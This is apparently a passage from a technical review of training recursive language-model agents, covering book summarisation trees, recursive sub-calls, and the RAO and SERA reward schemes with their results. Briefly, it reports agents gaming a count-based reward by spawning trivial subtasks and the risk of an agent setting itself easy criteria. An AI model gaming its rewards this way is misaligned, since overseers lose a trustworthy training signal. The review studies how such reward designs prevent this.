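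The drawback was that labellers judged each summary only against the text directly below it, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. A labeller one level up could not have noticed the error and would have approved a summary that accurately repeated it.

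Wu and colleagues started training on the first few passages of each book, since training on higher nodes is useless until the nodes below them produce plausible text. They then added the first summary of summaries, which completed what they call the first subtree, and finally drew nodes from the entire tree.

That last stage, training on the full tree, added little. Models trained only on the first subtree summarised whole books about as well, and the last large full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. On BookSum, a standard test, the first-subtree model scored 43.2 for word overlap with reference summaries and the full-tree model 41.5. Wu and colleagues suggest as possible reasons that they had tuned the large models very little, that labellers agreed less often when working from confusing summaries, and that the sampling gave too little weight to the passages. They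 could not rule out a bug.

Every node in this tree is the same kind of task, so a model trained on the lower nodes has already learned most of what it needs for the higher ones. This makes the tree a favourable case for training on sub-questions. Training may transfer less when an overseer's sub-questions differ in kind from the main question, as in the transit example.

### Imitating another model's splits

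A model can also choose how to split a task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long input outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code that inspects the input, cuts it up and calls a language model on the pieces. On a task that involves nearly every pair of entries in a dataset, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the input directly and 58.0 when it used this method, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls.

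GPT-5 needed no special training to split tasks into subtasks, but smaller models struggled. Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded a model with 480 billion parameters making 2,250 attempts at 750 tasks. They dropped attempts that scored zero or ended after one turn, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the remaining thousand or so. Its scores on four unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28.3%, and it worked more than three times as fast.

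Each training example came from the top of a tree and paired the root model's history up to some turn with the code it wrote next. The small model had answered the sub-calls itself, but those answers were never training targets. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that any general-purpose model can handle a sub-call because it is an ordinary request, so the hard part to learn is when and how to make one. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, the learner trained on answers and never on how to split tasks.

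A small model trained on a large model's transcripts also learns the large model's mistakes. The large model misused the command for giving a final answer in 16% of turns, and correcting such mistakes with a program before training made the small model much better. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, rewarding correct answers, and its performance improved on inputs of up to a million tokens.

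### Scoring each subtask by its own success

Rewarding only the final answer brings back the problem of credit assignment, now spread over a tree. A sub-agent may do its job perfectly and get nothing because another one failed. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) address this in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, or RAO. Their agent, a language model that acts by running code, can launch a copy of itself with a goal, and that copy can launch others. Training rewards every agent in the tree and updates the one set of weights they share. An agent with task X receives

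$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|C(X)|}\sum_{c\in C(X)} s(c),$$

where s is the success of a task on a scale from 0 to 1, C(X) is the set of subtasks that the agent delegated directly, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. The bonus is zero if the agent delegates nothing. With λ = 0.4, an agent that completes its task, and three of whose four children complete theirs, gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3.

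The bonus depends on the share of children that succeed because rewarding the number of successes encourages the agent to create unnecessary subtasks. When Gandhi and colleagues tried it, the agent launched more and more copies to do easy ones, and its success rate collapsed after 40 training steps. Ten children given trivial subtasks would earn a bonus of 4 under that rule, but at most 0.4 under the formula above.

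In one experiment, Gandhi and colleagues isolated the effect of scoring subtasks separately. They used TextCraft-Synth, a game in which an agent has to craft an item from ingredients that may also need to be crafted. A program can check whether each sub-agent made what its parent asked for. One version of the training rewarded each sub-agent based on its own check, and the other gave every sub-agent the root agent's reward. They ran both versions with and without a correction that gives each level of the agent tree equal weight, since sub-agents can greatly outnumber root agents.

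| Reward for a sub-agent | Levels weighted equally | No weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Success of its own subtask | 89% | 75% |
| Success of the root task | 79% | 61% |

This is one of the cleaner comparisons between intermediate and outcome supervision in a language model, because both versions choose how to split tasks and can delegate at test time. The gain of 10 to 14 points therefore comes from the training signal. However, the runs lasted only 100 training steps and used exact checks, which are rare outside games.

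The differences between recursive agents and single agents are larger but harder to interpret, because a recursive agent also uses its tree at test time. On hard crafting tasks, the recursive agent succeeded 88% of the time and the single agent 20%. Even with 25 tries and about twice as many steps, the single agent solved at most 48%. On a simple task of finding one relevant e-mail, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

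### Criteria written before the subtask starts

Grading each subtask as pass or fail doesn't distinguish a clean solution from a barely adequate one or measure whether the subtask was worth creating, and it requires a check at every node. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to fix all three problems in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (SERA) by training one model to solve, judge and choose subtasks, with a separate training signal for each ability.

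Before a child starts work, its parent writes a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. Suppose that in a cooking game the parent asks for a chopped carrot. It might give a weight of 0.5 to having the carrot, 0.3 to its being chopped and 0.2 to leaving the knife where others can use it. The list is then frozen, so the parent cannot adjust it to suit whatever the child does. When the child has finished, another run of the same model scores each criterion from 0 to 1, and the child's reward is

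$$s = g\sum_j w_j c_j,$$

where w_j and c_j are the weight and score of criterion j. The factor g is 0 if the child did not complete the subtask and 1 if it did. A child that delivers the chopped carrot but walks off with the knife gets 0.8.

An agent that sets and marks its own tests could learn to set easy ones. Training the criteria on the root task's reward would not prevent this, according to Lyu and colleagues, because the same weights produce the criteria and the solutions, and both could drift towards high scores without better work. They therefore tie the criteria to outside checks. At a point of delegation they clone the state of the game and collect eight attempts at the same subtask. A program or a separate language model, the judge, labels each attempt as a success or a failure. For every pair of one success and one failure, the criteria incur a penalty of

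$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - s_{\text{success}} + s_{\text{failure}}\big),$$

where δ is the margin by which the success ought to win. With a margin of 0.1, criteria that give the success 0.7 and the failure 0.8 incur a penalty of 0.2. Criteria so vague that both attempts get the same score incur 0.1. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to rank, and training skips the group.

The third signal rewards the choice of subtasks. A leaf is an agent that delegates nothing further. For a delegation e in a tree T, let L(e) be the leaves below it and L(T) all the leaves of the tree. If the root task earns reward R, the delegation earns

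$$R \times \frac{|L(e)|}{|L(T)|}.$$

Suppose the root delegates one subtask to agent A and another to agent B. B does its work alone, while A delegates to A₁, A₂ and A₃. The tree's four leaves are A₁, A₂, A₃ and B.

| Delegation | Leaves below it | Credit if the root task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Root to A | A₁, A₂, A₃ | 3/4 |
| Root to B | B | 1/4 |
| A to A₁, A₂ or A₃ | The child itself | 1/4 each |

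If the root task fails, every delegation gets zero.

Counting leaves is a crude measure of work. If B split its job into ten trivial pieces, the tree would have 13 leaves, and the credit for delegating to B would rise from 1/4 to 10/13 while the credit for A fell to 3/13. Under Lyu and colleagues' formula, a root that passes its entire task to a single child earns full credit, although they describe trivial hand-offs as earning almost nothing. Their limits of three levels of delegation and 20 steps per agent still allow some needless delegation. They report success rates and costs but not the shapes of the trees, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

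They trained a four-billion-parameter model on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, a cooking game in which several agents share tools and ingredients. Of every 20 updates, 16 trained the model to carry out tasks, two trained its delegations and two trained its criteria. The figures are average success rates over three runs.

| Reward for subtasks | Other training | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
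|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail (RAO) | None | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Pass or fail | Coverage reward | 68.9% | 51.3% |
| Pass or fail | Criteria | 72.5% | 45.6% |
| Scores on the agent's own criteria | None | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Scores on the agent's own criteria | Criteria | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| Scores on the agent's own criteria (SERA) | Criteria and coverage reward | 74.3% | 65.1% |

The full method beat RAO by 5.38 points on the crafting game and 13.14 on the cooking game. RAO scored higher in Gandhi and colleagues' own tests, but those tests allowed deeper trees and left out the hardest level of crafting tasks. On the cooking game, graded scores worked no better than pass-or-fail scores until the agent also learned to write good criteria, which added nine points.

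The evidence for the coverage reward is less convincing. The reward did not help RAO and slightly lowered SERA's score on the crafting game. On the cooking game, it raised the success rate from 5.4% to 22.9% at the highest difficulty but lowered it from 92.6% to 85.0% at medium difficulty. This pattern fits Lyu and colleagues' explanation that the choice of subtasks matters more when the subtasks depend on one another.

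They also report that the trained criteria outperform direct use of a judge. In the crafting game, rewards from trained criteria gave 74.8%, against 73.1% when Kimi, a much larger model, both wrote and applied the criteria. This is weak evidence, because the difference is about as large as the spread between runs. The evidence from the cooking game is stronger. RAO used the judge's verdicts directly as rewards there and reached 51.9%, while trained criteria reached 60.3% without the coverage reward. The full method also called the judge 36,000 times during training, compared with RAO's 148,000, but the extra attempts and scoring nearly doubled the training time.

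Lyu and colleagues attribute the gains to shared weights because they think learning to judge subtasks makes the agent better at solving them. The agent in the third row of the table casts doubt on this. It learned to write criteria with the same weights but got no rewards from them, and it scored six points lower than plain RAO on the cooking game. A simpler explanation is that better criteria make better rewards. How the criteria are trained also matters. When training also favoured criteria that spread the scores widely, whether or not the successes scored highest, accuracy on the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%.

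### How free the learner is to choose

In the book experiment, a program dictated every split, and the eight-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues learned to split tasks the way a larger model does. RAO and SERA let the learner choose how to split them. They reward a child for completing whatever its parent asked for, however it does so, and don't compare the resulting tree with an overseer's decomposition. This supervises the intermediate steps much more loosely than asking a learner to reproduce the overseer's sub-answers, but it still improved the training signal.

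Some of these rewards favour particular methods. With λ = 0.4, an agent that completes its task alone earns 1, while an agent that also delegates to one successful child earns 1.4, even if working alone would have taken less compute. In their main experiments, Gandhi and colleagues used this bonus only for long transcripts and set λ to zero for crafting and web research, where the starting model already delegated enough. SERA's coverage reward also goes only to agents that delegate.

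The criteria can also restrict how a child works. If a parent's list includes looking up the recipe first, a child that already knows the recipe loses marks for skipping that step. The ranking penalty discourages such a criterion if it lowers a successful attempt's score to near or below that of a failed one. But training never compares two successful attempts, so a familiar method can still score higher than an equally successful unfamiliar one.

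These experiments gave the learner few chances to find a surprising way to split a task. In the crafting game, the recipes list each item's ingredients, so the subtasks are obvious, and Gandhi and colleagues strongly recommended delegating them in the prompt. Their agent built deeper trees for deeper recipes, and at test time it went past the six levels allowed in training. On long transcripts, it nearly always succeeded with a single layer of sub-agents, each reading one chunk. The agent had usefully learned how much to delegate, but a person would have thought of both ways of splitting the task.

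A learner's own splits can also be worse than a person's. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of interdependent parts. The model solved 38.7% directly, 50.6% when it could split problems and call a model on the parts, and 65.6% when the prompt also advised it how to split them. In mathematics, splitting without advice lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while splitting with advice raised it to 32.0%. The test involved no training, so it doesn't show what a learner would do after practice, but it shows that an overseer's decomposition can contain information a strong model lacks.

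### Getting the tree back into one call

None of the systems described here distils its tree of calls into a single call, though Christiano and colleagues intended amplification to do this. RAO and SERA delegate subtasks at test time. Zhang and colleagues' small model learned from a larger one, but it still makes sub-calls.

Wu and colleagues decided against distilling their summariser into a single model because that model would have needed to take in an entire book at once, which GPT-3 could not do. Distillation would also have saved little computation, since most of the computation goes into reading the passages, and a single model would have to read them too. Distillation makes more sense for a task like permutation powering, where a short method can replace a large tree of subtasks.

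The gains from rewarding subtasks therefore apply to learners that keep using subtasks, and may not carry over to a learner that has to answer without them. These experiments also give the learner little incentive to find a method that uses less computation, because they reward success regardless of how much computation it takes. If an agent trained this way never finds a shortcut, the subtask rewards are not necessarily the cause. On hard crafting tasks that both kinds of agent solved, Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agent took 694 steps on average and the single agent took 252, though the recursive agent still finished in less than half the time because its sub-agents worked in parallel.

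The nearest attempt to train a model to do in one call what otherwise takes many uses a debate instead of a tree of calls. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) have several copies of a model, usually five, answer the same question, read each other's reasoning and revise their own. A single student model then learns from the record. In a pilot study, students trained on the final answers alone tended to overfit and generalised poorly. Training on the reasoning worked better, with an average gain of 4.8%, and the most consistent results came from adding a process reward model trained on the debates. Gains were smaller on kinds of problem the student had not trained on.

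This favours keeping the steps when distilling several calls into one, but the setup differs considerably from amplification. The debaters all work on the whole question, so there are no sub-answers to supervise. Luo and colleagues' student also writes out its reasoning before it answers, replacing several conversations with one longer text, whereas the 2018 learner had to do all the work in its activations.

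A learner may be unable to solve a task with a deep tree of subtasks in one pass unless it uses a different method from the overseer's. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) proves that error cannot fall below a certain level when a task is nested more deeply than one pass through the network can resolve. The depth that one pass can resolve grows with the number of layers. In a test with a 12-layer model, success dipped when a single call had to solve plans somewhat deeper than those in training. As amplification adds levels, a learner that followed the overseer's tree inside one pass would eventually reach this depth limit. It would then need a shallower method, but a training signal that required its activations to pass through every level would rule that method out.
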